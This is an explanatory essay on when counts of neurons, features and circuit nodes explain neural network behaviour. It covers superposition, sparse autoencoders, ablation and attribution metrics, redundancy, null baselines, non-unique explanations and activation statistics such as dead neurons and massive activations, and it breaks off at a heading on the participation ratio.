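# When counts of neurons and features explain neural network behaviour

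## Neurons, features and circuits: the things that are counted

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine learning that tries to work out how a trained neural network produces its outputs. Training sets the numbers inside a network, so the engineers who build one usually cannot say what a given part does. Researchers therefore divide the network into units and often report their findings as counts. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) extracted 4,096 features from a layer of 512 neurons. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control whether a language model continued a sentence with a singular or a plural verb. Whether such counts explain anything depends on what the units are and how researchers decided which ones to include.

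### One token through a layer

Most current language models are transformers, which take in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, gives the example of the unfinished sentence "The keys on the table", which should continue with "are", not "is".

Follow the last token, "table". The model looks up a vector for it, called the embedding. This vector starts the residual stream, a running sum at each token position to which every later component adds something. Each layer adds to the sum twice. The attention block adds a weighted mix of information from this position and the earlier ones, which is how the fact that "keys" is plural can reach the position of "table". The MLP (multilayer perceptron, also called the feedforward block) then works on each position separately, in three steps that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues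 (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out as follows:

1. A matrix, the up-projection, multiplies the residual vector and gives a new list of numbers, usually a longer one.
2. A fixed nonlinear function acts on each number by itself. The common function ReLU, for instance, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero.
3. A second matrix, the down-projection, turns the list back into a vector of the residual stream's length, and the layer adds this vector to the sum.

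After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the residual vector into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities.

A neuron is one coordinate of the list between steps 2 and 3, just after the nonlinearity, and its activation is the number it takes on a given input. In the gated MLPs of Meta's Llama models, the hidden value is a product of two projections, only one of which has gone through the nonlinearity, and the neuron is the value that enters the down-projection. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) instead calls every output coordinate of a linear step a neuron, so the coordinates that come out of step 3 would count as well.

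Those coordinates are not neurons. Suppose an MLP has two neurons, with activations 3 and 0.5 on "table", and the down-projection gives them the output vectors (1, −1) and (0, 2). The MLP output is 3 × (1, −1) + 0.5 × (0, 2) = (3, −2). The second coordinate, −2, is the sum of −3 from the first neuron and +1 from the second.

The coordinates of the MLP output are also arbitrary in a way that neurons are not. In a purely linear network, one could rotate a layer's coordinates by any angle and undo the rotation in the next matrix without changing the network's output. A nonlinearity prevents this. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If (1, −1) is first rotated by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls coordinates that the architecture singles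 out in this way a privileged basis. Neurons form a privileged basis, but the coordinates of the residual stream do not. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align meanings with single neurons, but does not guarantee it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues obtained circuits for verb agreement that were about 100 times smaller when they counted neurons than when they counted coordinates of the MLP output. They hypothesise that the privileged basis explains the gap.

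### Features and superposition

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, for example that the subject of the sentence is plural. Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in activation space, where each point is a possible list of activations. Two kinds of experiment can support the claim that a direction represents plurality. Researchers can test whether the activation vector's position along the direction predicts a plural subject, or they can add a vector to the activations and see whether "are" becomes more likely relative to "is". Levine distinguishes between these experiments because the vector that detects plurality may differ from the vector that produces it.

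It is unclear what makes something a single feature. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property that humans can understand, and any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They used the third, but conceded that it is slightly circular. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review with 29 authors, still found no satisfying formal definition. This makes features hard to count. If any function of the input qualifies, then "cat or car" is a feature alongside "cat" and "car", and the list never ends. Defining features by human understanding makes the total depend on who is counting.

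A monosemantic neuron responds to one thing. For example, some neurons in early layers of image classifiers respond to curves. A polysemantic neuron responds to several unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues cite a neuron in the image model Inception v1 that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. In their own small language model, they found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

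Superposition is a proposed cause of this. A network in superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, by using directions that are only nearly at right angles to each other. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate this by assigning red, green and blue to three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, and adding them in proportion to the amount of each colour. Because three features share two dimensions, some points are ambiguous. For example, a dark red (one third red, nothing else) and a salmon (full red, two thirds green, two thirds blue) land on the same point. If at most two of the three colours can be present at once, each point stands for only one mixture, but salmon and white can no longer be represented. This is why sparsity, meaning that few features are active on any one input, matters so much to the theory.

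Even a readable code has some noise. In Levine's example, five features share a plane, with directions 72 degrees apart. When two neighbouring features are both fully active, measuring along either direction gives 1.31 instead of the true value of 1. The extra 0.31 is interference, and a nonlinearity with a suitable threshold can filter out small amounts of it. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that a space can hold grows exponentially with its dimension.

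Polysemantic neurons do not prove superposition, although people often confuse the two. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which so few neurons could be active at once that superposition was impossible, and the neurons were still polysemantic. They explain this with an example of a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, each indicating a different next token. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts A's token perfectly and must guess among three tokens the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, about 0.82. If it fires for A and B, the model always guesses between two tokens and the loss is ln 2, about 0.69. Training reduces loss, so it favours the neuron that fires for two features. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, for example in the residual stream, which has no neurons.

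### Dictionaries and circuits

If features do not line up with neurons, researchers have to look for the features' directions. The most widely used tool is the sparse autoencoder, or SAE, a small network trained on activations recorded from the network being studied. Its encoder takes an activation vector x and computes a much longer list of numbers, f = ReLU(W(x − b) + c), where W is a learned matrix and b and c are learned offsets. Training penalises the sum of these numbers, so most of them are zero on any given input, and the list is called a sparse code. The decoder then rebuilds x by multiplying each number by its own learned direction and adding the results to b. The difference between x and the rebuilt vector is the reconstruction error. Bricken and colleagues chose the length of the code themselves, and tried lengths from 512 to 131,072 on the same 512 neurons.

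Each entry in the learned dictionary is a latent. Many papers call it a feature, but Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers often prefer "latent" because "feature" already has several meanings. The distinction matters for counting because a dictionary has, say, 4,096 latents only because someone chose that number, and the network may not use the properties that those latents pick out.

A circuit is a subgraph of the network's computation that is proposed to produce a given behaviour. Its nodes are units (neurons, latents, attention heads) and its edges are influences of one unit on another. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues, in a joint overview from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other groups, describe a small circuit in Google's Gemma-2 2B. Given "The state containing Dallas has its capital in", latents for Texas activate first and feed into latents that promote the answer "Austin".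 Other paths run from Dallas to Austin without passing through Texas. The latents come from transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate what an MLP computes. Such a graph is a hypothesis until someone intervenes on the units. It also covers only one prompt, so its size describes one run rather than a general method for finding capitals. Counting conventions can also increase the total, as when Arora and colleagues count the same neuron at two token positions as two nodes.

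### Ablation, attribution and the measurement of effects

Researchers test whether a unit matters by ablating it, which means replacing its activation and observing how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) compares the main versions of ablation. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, mean ablation sets it to its average over a dataset, and resample ablation sets it to its value on another input, usually one that differs from the original in a single respect.

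Zero, mean and resample ablation can give different effects for the same neuron. For example, a neuron might have activation 5 on "The keys on the table", 1 on "The key on the table", and 4 on average over a dataset, with each unit of activation adding 0.4 to the lead of "are" over "is". Zero ablation would then cut the lead by 2.0, mean ablation by 0.4 and resample ablation by 1.6. A researcher who counts every neuron with an effect above 1.0 would include this one under zero and resample ablation but not under mean ablation.

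All three answers are correct, because each kind of ablation removes something different. Zero ablation removes everything the neuron contributes, including a constant amount that later layers may depend on. It can also push the network into a state that no real input produces, and *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models, warns that zero ablation does this by construction. Mean ablation leaves the constant part in place. Resample ablation isolates only the difference between two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping "Angela Merkel is the leader of" for "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find the units that distinguish Merkel from Biden, but not units that represent, for both prompts, that the answer is a country.

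The result also depends on the direction of the replacement. In their invented example, a circuit completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron responds to the combination by raising the logit for "Prize". Replacing activations in the intact run with ones from random words shows that the head, the neuron and the embeddings of both words are all necessary. In the other direction, copying the neuron's activation alone from the intact run into a run on random words is sufficient to restore "Prize", because that activation already carries the result of everything before it.

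Ablating units one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each, which is slow when there are hundreds of thousands of them. Attribution estimates the effects instead. A single backward pass, the same calculation that training uses, gives the gradient of the output with respect to every activation, which is how steeply the output changes as each activation changes. Multiplying the gradient by the change in activation gives the estimated effect. For the neuron above this is 0.4 × (5 − 1) = 1.6, the same as under resample ablation, but only because the example is linear. In a real network the slope at one point can be close to zero even though a large change in the activation would substantially change the output. Integrated gradients, an older method, addresses this by averaging the slope at several points between the two activation values. Arora and colleagues used ten backward passes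 for it. They got better results from RelP, which holds the nonlinear parts of the network fixed at their values on the current input and needs one pass.

Ablation and attribution both require a single number for the output. Two common choices are the logit difference and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. The logit difference is the logit of the correct token minus that of a chosen incorrect one. The KL divergence compares the whole original probability distribution with the new one. It is the sum, over all tokens, of the original probability times the logarithm of the ratio of the original probability to the new one. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

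Suppose a model's vocabulary has two tokens, "are" and "is", with logits 2 and 0, and "are" is correct. The logit difference is 2 and the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12. If ablating a unit lowers the logit of "are" to 1, the logit difference falls to 1, the probabilities become 0.73 and 0.27, and the KL divergence is 0.88 × ln(0.88/0.73) + 0.12 × ln(0.12/0.27), or about 0.07. If the ablation instead raises the logit of "are" to 3, the logit difference rises to 3, so by that measure the unit was reducing the model's preference for the correct token. The KL divergence is again positive, about 0.04, because it measures the size of a change but not whether the change helped.

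With more than two tokens, the measures can give completely different results. Suppose we add a third token with logit 0, and an ablation lowers both "are" and "is" by 2. The logit difference stays at 2, as if the unit had no effect, but the KL divergence is about 0.31 because probability has moved to the third token. Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most for tracing a specific behaviour, but caution that it can also rise when an ablation only lowers the logit of the wrong answer. Plain probability is a third option, and its results can differ from those of logit difference. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) patched MLP outputs in GPT-2 XL, an early OpenAI model, and found that probability gave much more weight to the last token of a sentence's subject than logit difference did. The ratio they report is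 4.33 for probability and 1.22 for logit difference.

### Five counts

Researchers use these units and measurements to produce five kinds of number, each meant to answer its own question.

- Activation statistics record how many neurons become active on a set of inputs, or respond to a concept, and are meant to show where in a network information about that concept appears.
- The number of neurons per behaviour is meant to show how concentrated or spread out the machinery behind the behaviour is.
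- The number of meanings per neuron is meant to settle whether a person can read a single neuron as a sign of a single thing.
- The number of features per network, whether a theoretical capacity or the yield of a learned dictionary, is meant to measure how much the network represents.
- The number of nodes per circuit is meant to show how simple the computation behind a particular output is.

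## What a count must do to explain behaviour

Not every count explains behaviour. GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons, or 36,864 in all. That number describes the model's size, but nobody could use it to predict how the model will complete a given sentence. Other counts locate a behaviour. For example, Arora and colleagues controlled verb agreement using about a hundred neurons.

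A count can also set a limit. The single on/off neuron in the earlier example had only two states for four features, so the average loss could not fall below about 0.69. Two such neurons have four states, so the loss can fall to zero. The number of neurons explains the errors in this example because changing it changes the errors.

Finally, a count can support a prediction. Researchers who found their hundred neurons using sentences about keys might predict that ablating those neurons will disrupt verb agreement in sentences about dogs but won't affect the model's knowledge of capital cities.

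When a count only locates a behaviour, the number does not explain it. If anything explains why the model writes "are", it is the hundred neurons and how they influence each other.

### The argument from a small number

Researchers usually move from locating a behaviour to explaining it by arguing that the behaviour uses only k units, so those k units explain it. This argument depends on four premises, each of which suggests a test.

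1. The number k is a fact about the network, and does not just reflect how researchers divided it up. To pass, the count must stay the same when the units change but the network's function does not, or researchers must have a good reason for their choice of unit.
2. The k units produce the behaviour. They should be necessary (removing them changes the behaviour) and sufficient (keeping only them preserves it).
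3. The result depends on these units in particular. The count, or the score that comes with it, should beat a null baseline, such as the result for random units.
4. What holds for the prompts used to select the units also holds elsewhere. The units should predict something that played no part in their selection.

These tests are a summary of requirements from across the literature. The field has not agreed on them as a standard.

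### Rotation and the choice of unit

Suppose a layer has two units with activations (1, 0), and the next layer multiplies them by the weights (2, 3), giving an output of 2. Rotating the activations by 45 degrees turns (1, 0) into (0.71, 0.71). Rotating the weights to match turns them into (−0.71, 3.54), and the output is −0.5 + 2.5, which is still 2. The same two rotations preserve the output for every input, so the network behaves exactly as before, but the number of active units for this input has gone from one to two.

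This problem affects counts of residual-stream coordinates but not counts of neurons. For neurons, the rotation would have to work for every input, and the earlier example of (1, −1) showed that a ReLU prevents that.

Godfrey, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations*, determined which invertible linear changes made before a nonlinearity σ are equivalent to invertible linear changes made after it. These are the invertible matrices A for which some invertible matrix B satisfies σ(Ax) = Bσ(x) for every x. Every invertible matrix qualifies when there is no nonlinearity, but with ReLU, only those that reorder the neurons and multiply each by a positive number do. Neither operation changes how many neurons are active.

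Rescaling a neuron's weights can change a count that uses an activation threshold. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) states that a network's function stays the same if a ReLU neuron's input weights and bias are multiplied by a positive number and its output weights are divided by the same number. For example, a neuron with activation 0.5 and output weight 4 contributes 2 to the next layer, as does one with activation 5 and output weight 0.4. A count of neurons with activations above 1 includes only the second, while a count based on the effect of ablation includes both or neither. The gated MLPs of Llama models allow the same rescaling, because one of their two input projections has no activation function.

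One could rotate the activations after the ReLU and have the down-projection undo the rotation, but the rotated values would not be the ReLU's outputs, so they would not be neurons. Counting neurons is justified because they form a privileged basis.

Godfrey and colleagues also tested the idea on a five-layer image classifier. They applied either a random reordering and rescaling or a random rotation to one layer, froze the network up to that point, and retrained the later layers. The retrained network lost much less accuracy after the reordering and rescaling than after the rotation. In ResNet-50, another image classifier, individual neurons were easier to interpret than rotated combinations of neurons, but this advantage disappeared in a version with no activation function at the point they measured.

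Neurons may still be the wrong parts to count. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) concluded that the basis matters, but that no single basis is required for a network to reach the same accuracy. Godfrey and colleagues likewise found evidence that the neurons of two networks trained from different random starts are not just reorderings of each other. A neuron count is therefore well defined for one trained network, but it may differ in another network with the same skill. Counts of latents need a separate justification, because researchers choose the size of the dictionary.

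### When a part is relevant to the whole

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) summarises James Woodward's interventionist view, on which causal relationships depend on what would change if someone intervened on parts of a system. Ablation is one such intervention.

Carl Craver extended the idea to mechanisms in his 2007 book *Explaining the Brain*. He holds that a part belongs to a mechanism if changing the part changes what the whole does, and changing what the whole does changes the part. Couch, in *Mechanisms and Constitutive Relevance*, illustrates this with the eye. Eye drops that dilate the pupil affect how well the eye discriminates brightness, and blocking the light affects the pupil, so the pupil belongs to that mechanism. Waste products floating in the eye are also parts of the eye, but they contribute nothing to vision.

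Changing the activation of a neuron for verb agreement should change the relative probabilities the model assigns to "are" and "is", and changing the subject from "keys" to "key" should change the neuron's activation. Ablating the neuron tests only the first of these effects.

Craver's account faces two main objections. Couch argues that it tells researchers how to find evidence that a part is relevant, but not what relevance is. The Brains Blog's *A Note on Constitutive Relevance in Mechanisms* summarises a 2017 paper in which Baumgartner and Casini argue that nobody can intervene on a mechanism and its part independently, because one contains the other. In *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, Craver, Glennan and Povich replied by keeping a revised version of the two-way test as a rule of evidence. They say that relevance itself is causal betweenness, which for a neuron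 would mean lying on a causal path from the prompt to the output. Nearly every neuron in a transformer lies on some such path, so getting a small k also requires deciding how large an effect a neuron must have to be counted.

### Redundancy

Suppose a model answers correctly whenever neuron A or neuron B is active, and on some prompt both are. Ablating either neuron alone leaves the answer unchanged because the other is still active, but ablating both destroys it. A researcher who counts the neurons that change the answer when ablated alone gets zero. The smallest set that preserves the answer has one neuron, and the smallest set whose removal destroys it has two. All three counts are correct, so "this behaviour uses k neurons" is ambiguous unless the researcher specifies which count k refers to.

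*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this overdetermination and notes that preferring the smallest explanation does not help when two are equally small. Showing that A suffices also does not reveal B. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes more generally that an analysis can identify a real causal pathway and miss others that contribute to the same behaviour.

Couch's account of relevance handles redundancy better than single ablations do. It builds on the philosopher J. L. Mackie's description of a cause as an INUS condition, an insufficient but necessary part of a condition that is itself unnecessary but sufficient. For example, a short circuit can cause a house fire by igniting something flammable nearby. The fire could have started another way, but the short circuit was a necessary part of how it did start. Similarly, a neuron can be essential to one pathway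 even if another pathway would have produced the same behaviour.

Redundancy can also be a matter of degree. Suppose ten neurons each add 1 to the logit difference and the rest of the model contributes −4.5, so that the correct answer leads by 5.5. Any five of the ten, which can be chosen in 252 ways, are enough to keep the correct answer ahead, and six must be removed before the model answers wrongly. If the rest of the model contributed −1.5 instead, two neurons would be enough and nine would have to be removed. Each neuron adds the same amount in both cases, so the counts differ only because the model's initial lead differs. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) measured redundancy in three small language models and also found that it seemed to depend on this lead.

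### Common dependence and the choice of baseline

Some units are necessary for many unrelated behaviours, so counting them does little to explain any one of them. Suppose that ablating neuron C cuts a model's lead by 80% on verb agreement, capital cities and arithmetic, while ablating neuron D cuts it by 80% on verb agreement and 1% on the other two. A study of verb agreement alone would treat C and D as equally important. But C supports all three tasks, much as a power supply supports everything a calculator does, and only D is specific to verb agreement. Many transformers have coordinates with very large, nearly constant activations, which may be examples of units like C.

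Yavuz found a group of neurons like this in Qwen3-0.6B, a small model from Alibaba. The task was ten two-option questions about capital cities. Yavuz selected 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 together cut the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons from the same layers had almost no effect. The group also passed a test of prediction, since zeroing it cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. But when Yavuz replaced the 12 activations with their values on questions about other capitals, the lead hardly changed. The activations were nearly constant across questions, typically within 0.12 of their mean, compared with a typical size of 2.5. Zeroing the neurons had removed a constant that the model relies on, with no sign that it had removed information about any particular city.

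The experiment was small, with one random group per question, but it shows that random neurons are a weak baseline. Comparing against them rules out only that damaging any 12 neurons would have the same effect. To rule out common dependence, researchers need activations from other questions of the same kind or a comparison with unrelated tasks. Applying Craver's second condition would also have revealed the problem, because changing the question barely changes these neurons.

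Choosing the best 12 of several thousand neurons creates a further problem. Even if every measured effect were noise, those 12 would beat 12 random neurons on the prompts used to choose them. The title of *Dead Salmons* refers to a 2009 experiment with the same problem. Neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people. Standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the emotions in the pictures, because it tested a great many locations without correcting for the number of tests.

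*Dead Salmons* therefore recommends running the whole method, including the selection step, on null models, such as models with random weights. If n of B null runs score at least as high as the real model, the p-value is (1 + n)/(B + 1). If none of 20 null runs scores that high, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

### Many explanations for one behaviour

Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve other practical goals. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, also require a valid mechanistic explanation to make testable predictions. Without this requirement, many explanations can fit the same data.

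*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) counted explanations in networks small enough to search exhaustively. It borrowed the idea of identifiability from statistics, where a model is identifiable if the data allow only one set of parameters. By analogy, an explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria used in interpretability research.

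Their main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each, trained to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logic gate, consistent with the neuron's activations, and found 45,543 interpretations in total, an average of 535.8 per circuit.

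Méloux and colleagues also started from algorithms and looked for matching neurons. Several algorithms compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A", and their intermediate steps differ. To test whether some neurons carry out a step, the researchers overwrote those neurons with their values on another input, made the corresponding change in the algorithm, and compared the outputs. They tried two algorithms and found 159 ways to assign steps to neurons that matched perfectly, with at least one for each algorithm.

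Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Choosing the sparsest circuit did not identify a unique interpretation either.

It is unclear how far this carries over to language models. XOR has only four possible inputs, apart from the noise added in training, so it gives little evidence for choosing between candidate explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. A language model has to do far more with its neurons, so it may have fewer valid explanations. But the same researchers found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last layers of a larger network trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones.

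There is also a theoretical reason to expect large models to have many circuits for the same behaviour. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) proves that several circuits with little overlap can be faithful to one behaviour. A network with n connections has 2ⁿ subsets of connections, so many different subsets must add up to nearly the same output. If the correct answer leads by a large enough margin, these subsets also give the same prediction.

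Circuits that agree on one measure can still differ on others. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) compared circuits from different but defensible analysis choices and found that they were not functionally interchangeable. Testing circuits on new inputs and interventions can therefore rule some out. These tests also check whether a circuit depends on the examples used to find it, which matters because *Certified Circuits* (2026) notes that using different examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit.

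A useful prediction covers both where the units should matter and where they should not. In another experiment, Yavuz used one phrasing of a two-step question to choose 12 neurons in the larger Qwen3-1.7B, then replaced their activations with those from a simpler question. Different subsets of the neurons ranked almost identically by effect on other phrasings, with a correlation of 0.98. On the question used to choose them, replacing the activations of all 12 reduced the correct answer's lead by a median of 152%, which put a wrong answer ahead. On other two-step questions, the reduction was only 18%. The capital-city neurons would have failed this test, because their effect was nearly the same on every question.

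Méloux and colleagues consider the reply that uniqueness does not matter, as long as an explanation lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use both Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. If the reply is right, the number of nodes in a circuit is a property of one useful description of the network, and an equally good one may have a different number. The size of the smallest faithful circuit would still be a fact about the network, given a choice of unit and a standard of faithfulness. But *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding minimal circuits is computationally intractable, so in large models a published circuit size is usually only an upper bound on the minimum.

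### Whether smaller explanations are better

A correct explanation may involve every component. In the LessWrong thread *Alex Gibson's Shortform*, one participant claimed that there is no reason to think a model uses only a sparse set of components on a given input. If it uses many, a circuit of ten attention heads may misrepresent the computation.

Another participant disagreed. A layer can carry out more computations than it has neurons, but the known methods for this work only when few of the computations are in use at once. This is a reason to expect some sparsity, but "few" is relative to the total. A model that can do 100,000 computations might use 1% of them on each input, and an explanation would still need 1,000 parts.

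Some counts are small because the method was designed to produce small counts. In AXRP's *Lee Sharkey on Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a podcast interview, Sharkey describes a method that splits a network's parameters into components that add up to the original. It optimises for using as few components as possible on any one input, and for making each component simple. Without the simplicity requirement, the method could return any network as a single component, which would explain nothing about how the network works.

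The best argument for small explanations is that people can check them. A group of 12 neurons has 4,096 subsets, and Yavuz measured the effect of every one. A group of 100 has about 10³⁰, too many to test. *Dead Salmons* also cites evidence that people can mentally simulate only a handful of interacting components. But being easier to check and simulate does not make an explanation more likely to be true. Researchers can measure what a small explanation leaves out by keeping only the chosen units active and checking how much of the behaviour remains. If one 50-neuron circuit preserves 95% of the logit difference and another preserves 60%, the second leaves eight times as much unexplained.

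## What activation statistics show

The easiest counts to collect come from observing a network without changing it. Researchers run the network on many inputs, record the activations, and calculate how often each neuron fires, how much more strongly it responds to one kind of input than to others, or how many neurons it takes to predict a label. Without interventions, these statistics rarely show that a neuron is necessary for a behaviour, but some still predict what the network will do.

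### How often neurons fire

A neuron's firing frequency is the fraction of tokens on which it is active. For example, a neuron active on 3,000 of a million tokens has a firing frequency of 0.3%. With ReLU, "active" means above zero. The smoother activation functions in most current models almost never return exactly zero, so researchers have to choose a threshold, and the count depends on their choice.

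In *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023), Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis studied OPT, a family of ReLU models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran the models on more than 20 million tokens of varied text and found many "dead" neurons, which never fired. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons were dead. The dead neurons were in the first half of the network, and larger models had more of them.

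A count of dead ReLU neurons does support one causal conclusion. Removing all of them would leave the model's output unchanged on the text used for the count, because their activations on that text are already zero. The conclusion does not extend to other text. A neuron that fires once in a billion tokens would probably look dead in a sample of 20 million, and Voita and colleagues could not distinguish such neurons from ones that can never fire.

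Many of the living neurons in the first half responded to particular words. The researchers called a neuron a token detector if it fired at least 95% of the time on each of up to five tokens, and those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its firing. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors among roughly 2.4 million neurons. Most detected variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather". More than 80% of the token detectors had output vectors pointing away from the tokens that triggered them, which suggests that they help erase the current word from the residual stream as the model predicts the next one. The researchers inferred this from the neurons' weights rather than from ablation.

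Other neurons responded to a token's position in the text. To find them, Voita and colleagues calculated the mutual information between position and firing, which is the average over all positions p of

fₚ ln(fₚ/f) + (1 − fₚ) ln((1 − fₚ)/(1 − f)),

where fₚ is the firing frequency at position p and f is the overall firing frequency. A neuron that always fires in the first half of a text and never in the second scores ln 2, or about 0.69. One that fires on 60% of tokens in the first half and 40% in the second scores only 0.02, below their cutoff of 0.05. In the second layer of the smallest model, ten positional neurons covered all 2,048 positions between them.

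### How selective neurons are

Firing frequency does not distinguish a neuron that fires only for dogs from one that fires equally often at random. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured this preference in image classifiers with a selectivity index:

selectivity = (highest class mean − mean over the other classes) / (highest class mean + mean over the other classes).

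If a neuron's mean activation is 0.9 on dogs and 0.1 on everything else, its selectivity index is (0.9 − 0.1)/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. An index of 0 means the neuron responds equally to every class, and 1 means it responds to only one. Multiplying a neuron's activations by a positive constant leaves the index unchanged, so it avoids the rescaling problem that affects activation thresholds.

A neuron with a low index can still be informative. Suppose there are ten classes, and a neuron has activation 1 on five of them and 0 on the rest. If one of the five is taken as the class with the highest activation, the mean over the other nine is 4/9, so the index is only 0.38, even though the neuron perfectly separates five classes from the other five.

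Morcos and colleagues tested whether selective units matter more than unselective ones. They trained a small network on handwritten digits, an 11-layer convolutional network on CIFAR-10 (a dataset of small photographs in ten classes) and a 50-layer convolutional network on the larger ImageNet dataset. In the convolutional networks, they treated all of a filter's outputs across the image as one unit. They set each unit to zero and measured how much the loss rose. The rank correlation between selectivity and the rise in loss was only 0.095 in the digit network. In the CIFAR-10 network it was −0.428, so more selective units tended to matter less, a pattern that came mainly from the early layers. Selectivity did not predict importance in the ImageNet network either.

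Ablating units one at a time could miss the importance of selective units if other units are redundant with them. In *Selectivity considered harmful*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) describe a 2018 replication in which ablating single units reproduced the original result, but ablating several together suggested that selectivity helps. They also cite a study by Ukita in which units selective for edge orientation mattered more than others.

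Leavitt and Morcos changed how much class selectivity networks learned by adding a term for it to the training loss. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) summarises the result: networks do not need to learn class selectivity, and learning it can impair them. This is much stronger evidence than single ablations, which show only what a finished network relies on. But *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) found that selectivity is important for learning in the first epochs (passes through the training data). Selective units in a finished network may therefore be left over from a stage of training when they mattered more.

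### Massive activations

A few activations in a language model can be thousands of times larger than the rest. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. These activations are coordinates of the residual stream, not neurons. For short inputs to Llama 2 7B, the residual stream after a layer contained about 40,000 numbers, of which at most four were massive. They always occurred in the same two coordinates, at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest was about 2,600, and the median was 0.2.

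Sun and colleagues set these four massive activations to zero at the layer where they first appear. The model's average accuracy on five question-answering benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%, and its perplexity became infinite. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better.) Zeroing the same number of median-sized activations did no harm. When they instead set the massive activations to their means, accuracy was 68.94% and perplexity hardly changed. Like the neurons that Yavuz found in Qwen3-0.6B, the massive activations provide a constant that the model depends on but carry very little information about the text.

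Part of the reason is that each block of the network rescales its input to a fixed length. If one coordinate is 2,600 and the other 4,095 are about 0.5, the others have a combined length of about 32, little more than 1% of the whole vector's length. Rescaling preserves this ratio, so the next block receives nearly the same input whatever the word was. Many attention heads direct most of their attention to these tokens, which researchers call attention sinks.

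A trained Llama 2 needs its four massive activations, but later work shows that a language model does not have to develop any. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, found that one or two early blocks add the extreme values and a few late blocks cancel them. They could suppress either massive activations or attention sinks by changing the architecture or training, without making the model worse at predicting text. *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also reports suppressing massive activations while keeping attention sinks, and argues that massive activations help stabilise gradients during training.

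The damage from zeroing massive activations also varies. *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) zeroed them in a wider range of models, and perplexity exceeded 10²⁴ in some but stayed near 10 in another. The link between activation size and attention is also weaker in some newer architectures. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) studied models that replace most of their attention layers with a variant that needs less compute, and found that attention sinks ranked lower in activation size, and less consistently, than in ordinary transformers.

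The number four also depends on the choice of coordinates. At the first token of Llama 2 7B, the two massive values have a combined length of about 3,000. A random rotation would spread this over 4,096 coordinates, at about 46 each, and almost certainly none would meet the usual definition of a massive activation. The residual stream has no privileged basis, so it is surprising that training concentrates these values in so few coordinates. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) attributes this to the optimiser, the algorithm that updates the weights, rather than to the architecture.

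### The participation ratio

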